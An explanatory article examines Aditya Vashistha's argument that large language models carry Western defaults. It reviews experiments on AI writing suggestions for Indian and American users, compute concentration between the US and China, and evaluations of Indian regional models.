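# Aditya Vashistha on Western bias in AI and culturally inclusive design for the Global South

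## What Vashistha argues

Aditya Vashistha, an assistant professor of information science at Cornell University, designs and studies technology for people the industry seldom thinks of as customers, including community health workers in India, blind users of social media and people who have difficulty reading. Some of his work concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. He argues that companies have built these models around the values of Western societies and that the models therefore serve most of the world badly. He wants the people they serve badly to help shape the design, testing and governance of AI. Most of these people live in the Global South, meaning the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia.

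Vashistha earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington. According to Princeton University's *Towards Globally Equitable AI* (2026), the notice for an October talk, systems from his work have reached more than 300,000 people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In New India Abroad's *Cornell recognizes Aditya Vashistha with faculty award*, he describes his field as technology "for the left behind". His research on AI in medicine began with the people who would have to use it. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, including Vashistha, conducted a qualitative study of how community health workers in rural India see AI, reasoning that these workers would have to fit any new tool into the care they already give.

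Vashistha directs Cornell's Global AI Initiative, a university-wide effort to bring perspectives from around the world into how people build, evaluate and govern AI. The programme for Cornell's one-day April 2026 symposium, *Artificial Intelligence and the Global South*, lists him as an organizer and as a speaker on safety and ethics.

### How a model gets its defaults

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then refine it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare candidate answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. Either stage can tilt the model toward a culture without any rule favoring that culture. If a user asks for a story about a wedding without naming a country, the model fills in the dress, the food and the number of guests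 with its defaults, which are whatever was common in its training text and popular with the raters.

A Western-centric model defaults to Western, mostly American, facts, tastes and values. It may still describe a Nigerian wedding well if a user asks for one. Vashistha objects to what the model produces when users don't specify a culture, and to which users have to specify one.

Much of the Western bias in AI starts with the training text. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) traces most of this material to websites, social media, news archives and digitized documents that come largely from North America and Europe. Vashistha also sees bias entering at other stages. In Infosys' *Safe AI vs. Fair AI with Cornell University's Professor Aditya Vashistha*, an interview for the research arm of an Indian technology company, he said that bias against disabled people runs through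 the whole pipeline, from data selection and model design to fine-tuning, human feedback and the finished application. He also pointed to tokenization, which splits text into the units a model processes. He said the usual algorithms suit Western languages but sometimes do poorly with agglutinative ones, such as Tamil and Turkish, which build long words from many small meaningful parts. Adding more Tamil text to the training data would not by itself fix the tokenization problem.

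### From a minority's values to everyone's text

In the Infosys interview, Vashistha said that GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have "Eurocentric and Western-centric" values, and that those values belong to 15% of the world's population. He argues that the models poorly encode the knowledge, beliefs and rituals of the other 85%.

He gave no source for either number, but they roughly match population figures. Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand have about 1.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 16%. But he has not always used the 85% for the same people. In remarks reported by New India Abroad, it refers to the share of the world "limited to a low income", which is a different population, since both groups of countries have many prosperous and many poor people. Population shares also don't show how much worse a model works for someone in Lagos than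 for someone in London, or whether the 85% want the same things from it. The 15% are not uniformly well served either. Vashistha said the early voice assistants, Alexa and Google Home, worked really well for "urban white men" in the West, a much smaller group.

If Vashistha is right about the defaults, the figures show the scale of the mismatch, because the products are used everywhere. He told Infosys that anyone with a digital device now feels the effects of AI, and that governments use it to deliver services. He gave Axios a modest example of a default, saying that models will often describe all Indian food as "rich and aromatic and spicy", although regional cuisines differ in which spices they use and how much. The description fits many dishes, so a reader who does not know better has no reason to doubt it.

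The claim that users adopt a model's Western defaults is central to Vashistha's argument. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how a Western-centric model's writing suggestions affect users in India and the United States. The suggestions moved writing toward Western styles, an example of cultural homogenization, the process by which people from different cultures come to write or express themselves more alike. This can happen without anyone being persuaded of anything, because accepting a suggested phrase with one keystroke is easier than thinking of a replacement.

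The bias could also reinforce itself. People publish what they write with a model's help, and companies gather published text to train the next model. Writing from India would then already lean toward Western style when it entered the training data, so collecting more of it would help less. This is the most worrying version of the argument and the least certain. Vashistha does not make it in the Infosys interview, where he focuses on what the models already lack.

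Whether such a loop would build up over time depends on how people write without the assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that half of what a group publishes is assisted, and that assistance removes a fifth of the difference between the group's style and the Western default. The difference in its published text then shrinks by a tenth. If writers' unaided style drifts to match what they now read, each further round removes a tenth of what is left, and about 40% of the original difference is gone after five rounds. If their unaided style stays the same, the loss stops at the first tenth. Developers could also weaken the loop by filtering out assisted text or giving older writing more weight.

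Some critics make a stronger charge, which is known as AI colonialism. They say AI companies repeat colonial patterns by drawing data and labor from poorer countries and returning products built on Western norms. Nick Couldry, co-author of a book on the subject, told Axios that taking the data is itself a "deeply colonial act". Vashistha appears in the same article, but only with his remark about food. His argument doesn't depend on the charge of colonialism, because the defaults would be just as Western if every author had agreed to the use of their text as training data.

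In the same article, Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, noted that Indigenous communities deliberately keep some of their knowledge private. Much other knowledge is passed down by word of mouth and never written down. Better representation is therefore difficult, because a fuller dataset may be impossible or unwelcome for these communities, and they need developers to give them the chance to say which.

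### Safety as good service

Vashistha presents his argument as one about safety as well as fairness. He told Infosys that people often define safe AI too narrowly, as AI that is unbiased and fair. In his view, a safe system must also avoid quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works worse for some groups of users than for others. He says safety covers "what AI should do" as well as what it should not, and a safe system "really needs to support everyone". Infosys' *Generative AI for social good*, a write-up of his remarks around a company summit in Bangalore in 2025, gives the same definition.

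Vashistha illustrated the point from his own experience with voice assistants, which suited urban white men but did less well with his Indian accent. A speaker that mishears a song title is a nuisance, but the stakes are higher in healthcare, education and criminal justice, the fields where he sees AI moving fastest. For example, a health worker might ask about a feverish infant in Hindi and get a vaguer answer than the same question would get in English. By Vashistha's definition, that system is unsafe even if nobody has misused it and it has produced nothing offensive.

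Much of AI policy uses the word "safety" differently, to mean preventing misuse, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its operators cannot stop. Tech Policy Press lists frontier risks, the dangers of the most capable models, among the priorities of the first three international AI summits, at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It credits the later summit in India with turning attention to the needs of the Global Majority, another name for the populations Vashistha has in mind. According to the notice for his Princeton University talk, even conversations about AI's risks "are rooted in Western contexts". In the Infosys interview, he discussed one kind of misuse, deepfakes and the propaganda that spreads on WhatsApp and Facebook, but did not bring up loss of control.

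The two meanings of "safe" call for different work. A model that refuses every request is safe from misuse, but it fails Vashistha's test because it supports no one. The usual response to a model that could help build a weapon is to withhold or restrict it, while a model with poor Hindi needs better data, more testing and wider access. A regulator who calls both models "unsafe" still has to decide which problem justifies stopping a release, and the broad definition doesn't help with that decision.

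There is still a practical case for calling bad service a safety failure. Developers test for what they count as safety before releasing a product, but they can leave what they count as quality for a later version, so the safety label makes bad service a higher priority. Bad service can also weaken protection against misuse. If a filter catches fewer dangerous requests in Yoruba than in English, an English speaker can exploit the gap with a translation tool.

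Both meanings of safety, avoiding catastrophe and avoiding poor service, matter to rich countries and the Global South alike. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) urge the same countries that Vashistha wants developers to serve better to concern themselves with very powerful systems. Kenya's government, for example, may reasonably want both kinds of safety and resent having to choose.

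### The contest between America and China

In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay published in TIME on 21 November, Vashistha (2026) turns from what AI models contain to who controls them. The essay describes a competition between Washington and Beijing in which other countries have little say. As Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarizes the argument, countries around the world are adopting AI in schools, hospitals and government offices, but people outside those countries largely set the safety standards, choose which languages the leading models support and decide whose values the models reflect. Vashistha argues that the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for, whose needs it serves and how governments oversee it.

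He supports this with figures on computing capacity, data centers and researchers. Newsroom America reports him as saying that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries. The International Energy Agency estimates that the two countries used about 70% of the electricity that data centers consumed in 2024. In a Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, three-quarters worked for employers in the United States or China.

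The computing figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which released them on 27 October. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the estimate is based on customs records and includes chips that China makes for itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, says customs records work so well here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The same report puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, so the concentration is growing. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of performance is lower because the country relies on weaker chips, partly because of American export controls. An older Epoch AI estimate, which measured the performance of computing clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The American share stays between 70% and 80%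 across these estimates, while China's varies with the method.

These numbers support Vashistha's complaint about concentration better than they support the word "bipolar". The rest of the world, at 18%, is well ahead of China in new computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The electricity and researcher figures combine the United States and China, so they cannot show how close the two are. The numbers are also a poor measure of the Global South's share, because "the rest of the world" includes Germany and Japan.

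Companies also hold this power. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government can decide which countries may buy the best chips, but companies mostly decide what a model offers by default to a student in Dhaka. A country that wants a say therefore has to get it from companies as well as governments.

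The essay also divides insiders from outsiders differently. In the Infosys interview, the privileged group was the West, and the neglected 85% of the world's people must have included China, which has about 17% of the world's population. Without China, the figure would fall below 70%. In the essay, China is one of the two powers, and France and Japan are among the countries that wait for others to decide. Vashistha is still concerned with values and languages, but a less Western model would no longer be enough for him if it came from Beijing on the same terms. A correction by an American company wouldn't be enough either, because teaching its model the difference between Bengali and Gujarati cooking would give people in Kolkata and Ahmedabad no more say over what the company did next.

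## The experiment on AI writing suggestions in India and the United States

Vashistha's main evidence that people take on a model's Western defaults is an experiment that Agarwal and colleagues presented in 2025 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. All the participants had spent their whole lives in one of the two countries, and all wrote in English. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with an AI autocomplete. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without AI.

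Each person wrote four texts of at least 50 words. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion, with visible things such as food on the outside and values at the core. Whenever a writer in the AI groups paused, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, suggested up to ten words in grey. The writer could accept them with the tab key or keep typing.

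The researchers did not tell the model to be American. They had tested that instruction beforehand, and the suggestions defaulted to Western culture with or without it. The first food the model suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The Indian participants were not typical of Indians. About 85% had a university degree, and Agarwal and colleagues think people who work on an international platform may know American culture better than most Indians do. That would probably make the measured effect too small.

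### How far the writing converged

The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared each pair of texts on the same topic using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when two texts are more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The increase has a Cohen's d of 0.44, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

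This score cannot show which group moved toward the other, so the researchers also compared each group's AI-assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. Indians with AI wrote more like unaided Americans (d = 0.22), and Americans with AI wrote more like unaided Indians, though to a lesser extent (d = 0.12). AI also made writing more similar within each group.

A model with a bland style would produce much of this pattern by pulling everyone toward the same phrases. Only the larger shift in the Indians' essays points to Western influence in particular. Part of that extra shift may come from heavier use, because the model supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to adjust for this difference because they regard greater trust in AI as a cultural trait that exposes Indians to more harm. That choice makes sense for studying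 how the product affects Indians who use it, but it leaves open how much of the shift is toward American writing and how much is toward GPT-4o's.

The significance test also overstates the certainty of the result because it treats every similarity score as a separate observation. The researchers compared 2,784 scores without AI to 4,176 with it, but these came from 53 and 65 writers. Each text appears in dozens of pairs, so one unusual writer changes dozens of scores. This does not affect the size of the rise in similarity.

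The similarity measure is less open to doubt. Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that changes in text length can create false signs of convergence. They reviewed 31 studies and found this risk mostly in comparisons over time and in older types of embedding. They rated no study at risk if it compared groups at one time using a commercial embedding service, as the CHI experiment did. The four groups in the CHI experiment also wrote texts of similar length.

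In a second test, a simple statistical classifier used a text's embedding to predict whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the leave emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people using AI were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The classifier got about 39 emails right, three more than that guess would have. By a rough calculation, the 23-point drop is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This drop is the study's best evidence that AI made the two groups' writing hard to tell apart.

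### Grammar, missing references and Diwali

Error correction by the model doesn't by itself explain why Indian writers converged on American English. Agarwal and colleagues ran the texts through a grammar checker with more than 6,000 rules, after turning off its spelling rules, which would have flagged Indian names. Errors fell by similar amounts in both countries, but the drop was statistically significant only for the Americans.

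Another possibility is that Indians using AI named fewer Indian dishes and festivals, which would have removed the classifier's easiest clues. The researchers repeated the test on random subsets of the embedding, some with only 12 of the 3,072 numbers, and accuracy was still lower with AI. This check is weak because embeddings spread information across many numbers, so even a few random ones can reflect a mention of biryani. The classifier did worst on the emails, which are a better check because a request for leave seldom mentions food or festivals.

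The essays illustrate these changes. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A participant without AI described making biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices", much like the stock description of Indian food that Vashistha complained about to Axios. Agarwal and colleagues say such phrases make Indians describe their own culture as a Western visitor would.

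Different people wrote the paired essays, however, and the examples are less one-sided than the paper suggests. It lists bursting firecrackers among the Diwali details missing from essays written with AI, but its example of such an essay mentions fireworks, oil lamps and painting the house to welcome prosperity. The biryani essay written with AI names the Hyderabadi version. In the appendix, an essay written with AI about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, describes offering a special dish to the household deities before the family eats it. The unaided Ugadi essay mentions the dish but not the offering. A count of such details by readers who didn't know which writers had used AI would be more convincing than selected pairs.

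The evidence that people changed their favorites is weaker still. Three Indians with AI chose sushi, and none without it did. Christmas was chosen by 12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it. The authors report that 54% of Indians without AI wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with it, or 16 of 36. But the names their appendix lists for the AI group add up to 23 of 36, or 64%, which reverses the result. The 16 appears to be the number of different Indian names, two of which were chosen by more than one person.

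A cartoon on the paper's first page shows a user who wants to write about the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan but settles for Sylvester Stallone. In the experiment, five Indian participants using AI suggestions wrote about Khan and two wrote about Stallone. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested.

Indians used a more varied vocabulary when they wrote with AI, contrary to the usual picture of AI making prose monotonous. When writing alone, they repeated words more often than Americans did, but this difference disappeared with AI. The change made the two groups more alike, though someone who values a rich vocabulary might call it an improvement.

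### Who saved more time

The time savings do not support the claim, also made by Agarwal and colleagues, that AI helped Americans more, which they connect to quality-of-service harms. Indians averaged 278 seconds per text without AI and 180 with it, a saving of 35%, while Americans averaged 232 seconds without it and 161 with it, a saving of 30%. The difference was not statistically significant.

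The American advantage appears only when the researchers divide each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Suppose an Indian and an American both write 0.4 words a second with AI, but the Indian accepts four suggestions and the American accepts two. The Indian scores 0.1 and the American 0.2, even if AI sped them both up equally. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower on this measure whether or not the suggestions suited them. They also wrote more slowly without AI, which would lower their scores further.

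The claim that Indians had to do more repair work has a similar problem. Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues found it highly significant because they drew 100 random samples from the same texts and tested them as if each were new data. Drawing more samples would have made almost any gap look significant. People who accept more suggestions also have more chances to modify one.

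### Later studies and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison with a newer model, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The closest study to a replication, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), also used GPT-4o. It gave similar writing tasks to 149 Indians and Americans, mainly to test whether telling people about an AI's values makes them rely on it less. Among those who weren't told, the model supplied 51% of the Indians' text and 22% of the Americans', a wider gap than in the original experiment. Across the whole sample, Indians and Americans modified suggestions at similar rates. The study confirms that Indians rely on the suggestions more, but it cannot show whether their writing converged with the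 Americans', because nobody in it wrote without AI.

The best evidence from newer models concerns Japan. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 175 Japanese and American workers. Each participant wrote to a boss in their own language, first alone and then with two AI drafts, one blunt and one deferential. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers counted apologies, hedges and other marks of deference. Blunt drafts reduced these marks in Japanese emails by 3.7 per 100 words, and deferential drafts increased them in American emails by 4.9 per 100 words. Drafts that matched the writer's own culture had little effect.

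These shifts probably exceed those in everyday use, because Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose the drafts with the greatest contrast. Words from the draft also made up more than 85% of the finished email on average, so a draft far from someone's usual style was bound to move that email a long way. The experiment still shows that people will send a boss an email that breaks their own culture's manners, at least when the boss is imaginary. (Sakai and colleagues also cite the CHI experiment as evidence that AI reduces vocabulary diversity, which is the opposite of its result for Indians.)

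Prompt language also affected deference. When Sakai and colleagues asked the models for drafts in Japanese, the drafts contained about 10.5 marks of deference per 100 words, compared with 7.8 in English. When an Indian writes to the office in English, the language doesn't give the model this cue to be more deferential.

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) study what a model removes when an Indian asks it to polish an English email. They gave five small open models 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, including emails, social media posts and news articles. "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task". When asked to make a text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 53% of the regional expressions on the researchers' list, and 72% of those that convey politeness or rank. The paper's headline figure is much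 lower, at 10%, but the researchers found only 624 such expressions, so more than half of the texts had none to lose. Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the losses by 29%. No human writers took part, so the study cannot show how many would have restored the expressions.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports a similar result for research abstracts. When a language model rewrote the abstracts, traces of the author's native language became weaker. The paper describes this effect as an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract in full, and few researchers use AI that way.

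### From convergence to colonialism

Press coverage of the experiment used strong language. eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'* reported that AI assistants were making "billions of users in the Global South sound more like Americans", based on an experiment in which 36 Indians used one. Free Malaysia Today's *‘AI colonialism’* called the defense of cultural diversity against AI a "collective emergency". Vashistha was milder in the same article, saying that the study was among the first to show that AI writing tools "could lead to cultural stereotyping and language homogenisation", and that people writing alike is "not what we want".

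In their joint paper, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha call their results "concrete evidence" of "AI colonialism." The usual charge is that companies take data and labor from poorer countries. The researchers argue that users also adopt Western norms, even while supervising the text themselves. They call this cultural imperialism, meaning the dominance of one culture over others in a way that suppresses their knowledge, practices and languages. They add that writing shapes thinking, so repeated Western suggestions could lead people to see their own culture as inferior. They also say that text written with AI assistance could feed the same bias into later models.

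The experiment tested only the part of this account about adopting the model's style. The claims about data and labor come from other research, and a single session of four short texts cannot show a lasting change in how people think about their culture. Sakai and colleagues give a reason not to infer colonialism from convergence alone. Their American participants moved at least as far toward Japanese manners as the Japanese participants did toward American ones, and the two countries do not have the kind of colonial history the CHI paper refers to.

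That symmetry existed because the researchers chose the drafts. Outside the laboratory, an American writing in English rarely gets an email full of Japanese apologies, while autocomplete did suggest Christmas to an Indian typing the name of a favorite festival. The case for "imperialism" therefore has to rest on who sets the defaults and whether users can change them. Defaults are harder to change in autocomplete than in a chatbot, because users have nowhere to type an instruction.

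Many users, however, may want a global register of English. An engineer in Chennai applying for a job in Toronto could be glad to lose "do the needful", and could reasonably resent a researcher who called the loss harmful. Iker Erdocia makes a similar point about scholars in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, a discussion among linguists published by Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues (2026). Erdocia says AI can particularly help scholars who are early in their careers, write in several languages or have little institutional support, because journals expect a standard that many of them find hard to meet. But Erdocia remains agnostic about claims that AI democratizes publishing.

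Christian Mair replies, in effect, that the choice of standards has become too narrow. In Mair's trials, models asked for British English could not keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. When asked for Nigerian English, they produced text full of Nigerian Pidgin, which is distinct from the standard English of educated Nigerians. A Nigerian professor can thus get American English or a caricature of Nigerian English, but has trouble getting the English that Nigerian professors write. This supports the word "imperialism" better than the similarity scores do, because it concerns what users cannot get even when they ask for it.

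The CHI experiment doesn't show whether participants wanted the global register, since nobody asked them whether they preferred the result. They would more plausibly want it in a leave email than in an essay about their favorite festival. Some of the Indian participants may have simplified Diwali for foreign readers, but those writing without AI had the same readers in mind, and the published example of their writing still included the goddess.

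Payal Arora, in *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, objects to treating people in poorer countries as victims of technology. Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, has done two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazil and India and calls the people there "rational optimists" who try AI because it might solve their urgent problems. Arora argues that the West suffers from "pessimism paralysis" and assumes it can handle technologies that others need protection from. Arora cites a Stanford University survey in which 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais were optimistic about AI's benefits, compared with 39% of Americans. In a project with the UN Refugee Agency in Brazil, Arora found that refugees badly wanted to use digital tools, some to tell their own stories on video.

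Agarwal and colleagues discuss the Indians' 53% as possible overreliance. Arora would probably read it differently, and it may have been a sensible way to finish a paid task in two-thirds of the time. But someone can be optimistic about a tool without being content with its defaults, and the projects Arora praises include flood alerts fitted to particular places in the Philippines and monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers. An autocomplete that suggests Christmas to everyone doesn't fit the AI "shaped by place" that Arora wants. To find out whether the Indian writers lost something they valued, someone would have to show them both versions of their Diwali essay and ask which they would rather send.

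## Whether locally built models solve the problem

Countries that don't want foreign companies to set a model's defaults can build their own. A regional model is a language model built or adapted for one country or region, such as Jais for Arabic speakers or Nanda for Hindi speakers. People call it a sovereign model when a state backs it. Its developers can choose the training text and split words in ways that suit local languages, such as those of India, and a foreign supplier can't withdraw it.

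India has put public money into locally built models. The Indian startup Sarvam AI trained two models from scratch, entirely in India, on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. CIOL, a technology news site, puts the mission's budget at 10,372 crore rupees (more than $1 billion). Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) lists government agencies among the models' intended users.

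These models give India more control regardless of their values, but developers also promote regional models as culturally grounded. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, including Vashistha, tested that claim in *Fluent but Culturally Distant* (2025) on five models made for Indian languages and five global ones. The January 2026 version, retitled *Fluent but Foreign*, compares six of each and concludes that the Indic models are no closer to Indian values or practices than the global ones. Five of the six Indic models were adapted from Llama, Gemma or Mistral models, so the study mostly tests whether adapting a foreign model brings it closer to Indian culture.

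### Scoring a model against a population

Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the values and practices of a given population. To measure values, the researchers took 94 questions from international opinion surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. One asks about the morality of drinking alcohol:

| Answer | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 10% | 32% |
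| Morally unacceptable | 70% | 16% |
| Not a moral issue | 16% | 47% |

The researchers compare the probability a model gives each answer with each country's percentages. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. India and the United States score about 0.51 when compared with each other on the alcohol question, excluding people who gave no answer.

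Suppose a model gives "acceptable" 30%, "unacceptable" 30% and "not a moral issue" 40%. It scores 0.63 against India and 0.87 against the United States, a difference of −0.24. The researchers divide this by the largest difference possible on the question, 0.49 (1 − 0.51). The result is −0.48, about halfway between neutral and a perfect match with Americans (−1).

In the first version, every model leaned American on this rescaled measure. An Indic model called Aryabhatta had the smallest average lean, at −0.47. Before rescaling, Aryabhatta and two other Indic models had looked neutral, and Agarwal and colleagues say the rescaling exposed a hidden bias. But the figures are inconsistent. The researchers excluded questions on which the two countries scored above 0.6, so they always divided by at least 0.4, and by 0.52 on average. With those divisors, a rescaled average of −0.47 requires an original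 average of −0.07 or lower. The January version gives Aryabhatta +0.02. Unless the researchers reran the model in between, either one of the figures is wrong or their calculation differed from the one they describe.

A model that gives every answer equal weight can also seem closer to American views. On the alcohol question, such a model would score 0.65 when compared with Indian responses and 0.82 when compared with American ones, because Americans are more evenly divided among the three answers. Airavata, another Indic model, scored 0.58 or 0.59 for both countries whether the researchers asked in English or Hindi, so it may barely have processed the questions.

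The first version claimed that an average American predicts Indian values better than any Indic model. This claim came from a separate test, which used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place countries and models on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Every Indic model in the first version was farther from India on the map than the United States was, however the researchers worded the prompt.

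The abstract of the January version still makes the claim, but the body limits it to default prompts. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M, an Indic model added for that version, is closer to India than the United States is. Mistral 3.1, the French model on which Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M, is even closer.

The claim fails on the 94 opinion questions. American answers have an average similarity of 0.48 to Indian ones, and four of the six Indic models score higher, from 0.54 for Nanda to 0.61 for Gajendra. All five global models in this comparison score below 0.48. But guessing also scores higher than the average American, as it does on the alcohol question, so whether a model scores above or below the average American shows little about how well it understands India.

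### What local training added

The tests of practices are easier to interpret because they have right answers. CulturalBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about customs, each checked by five people. All 12 models did better on its 20 American questions than on its 46 Indian ones. The Indian questions may be harder, so it is fairer to compare each Indic model with its foreign parent on the same questions. Gajendra and Airavata got 45% and 52% of the Indian questions right, against 57% for their parent, Llama 2. Sarvam-M got 79%, against 81% for its parent, Mistral. Only Aryabhatta did better than its parent, with 53% against 50%.

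Some of that loss may reflect a weaker ability to follow test instructions rather than lost knowledge. Indian developers often start from a raw model, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the developers' finished models with the versions that Meta, Google or Mistral had already trained to follow instructions.

Sarvam-M did worst on etiquette. In one of 29 Indian scenarios, a guest passes the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral rated this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M rated it acceptable. Across the scenarios, Sarvam-M was right 35% of the time, barely better than guessing among three answers, while Mistral was right 61%. By a rough calculation, the gap is twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but 29 scenarios are too few to measure it precisely.

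Prompting did little to improve models' knowledge of customs. Telling a model to answer as an average Indian raised its score on the Indian questions by three points at most. Asking in Hindi lowered scores, from 85% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 61% to 54% even for Nanda, a model made for Hindi speakers. Machine translation of the questions may have contributed. In some studies, prompts have worked better for values. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an audit in which naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT-4 models closer to the values of 71–81% of countries, though a substantial gap remained.

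Agarwal and colleagues also extended the writing task from the CHI experiment to Sarvam-M, comparing essays by a total of 115 Indians. Essays written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to essays Indians wrote unaided, compared with 0.559 for essays written with GPT-4o. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali where GPT-4o had suggested Christmas, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, and it suggested a barbecue to a participant who chose India's Independence Day.

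When the researchers told Sarvam-M that its user was Indian, all its first suggestions became Indian. They play this down because the prose stayed generic, with "spices that tell a story", and the similarity score hardly changed. A user who wants to write about dosa rather than pizza might still consider it a large improvement. The study had no group using GPT-4o with the same instruction, so it can't show whether the improvement requires an Indian model.

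### Scarce data or costly computing

Agarwal and colleagues suspect the main cause is a shortage of culturally grounded data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English training instructions and added only a little original text, such as 6,000 Hindi how-to articles. Translating an instruction about planning Thanksgiving dinner into Hindi doesn't change its subject. The researchers also cite earlier work in which further training on culturally representative data helped more than prompting.

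Two models in their study complicate the explanation. Aya's developers used a large multilingual dataset, and an Indian company appears to have trained Krutrim from scratch, yet both models lean American. The training text may have been multilingual but contained little about local life. But unless researchers can measure how culturally grounded a dataset is before training, they can blame the data for any disappointing model.

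Sarvam AI's new models are a better test because they were not built from a foreign model. The early results are poor. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which has 534 questions on Indian culture in each of ten languages, Sarvam 30B scored between 33% in Tamil and 44% in English, while Google's Gemma 4 31B scored between 61% and 70%. The two models are less evenly matched than their names suggest because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), the Sarvam models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

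A test from India's technology ministry suggests the opposite. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), the older Sarvam-M scored 60% on "cultural knowledge", while four foreign models scored 10–30%. But the ministry asked each model only five questions, and the difference between the best and worst was not statistically significant. The question bank covers the constitution, health schemes and crop prices, which most people would call civics. The grader was Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 20% on the same test.

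Buyers also cannot easily compare developers' own results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers report scores on largely different tests. All these results for the new models concern knowledge or general ability, so they do not show whether training from scratch changed the models' values.

China is a larger test of locally built models, because its companies have far more local-language text than India's and its government requires models to embed "socialist core values". In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese. On the World Values Survey items, this lean toward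 American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models, and prompting in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity reduced it only slightly. The study left out questions about political regimes, the subject that matters most to Chinese censors, because it had no Chinese responses to them.

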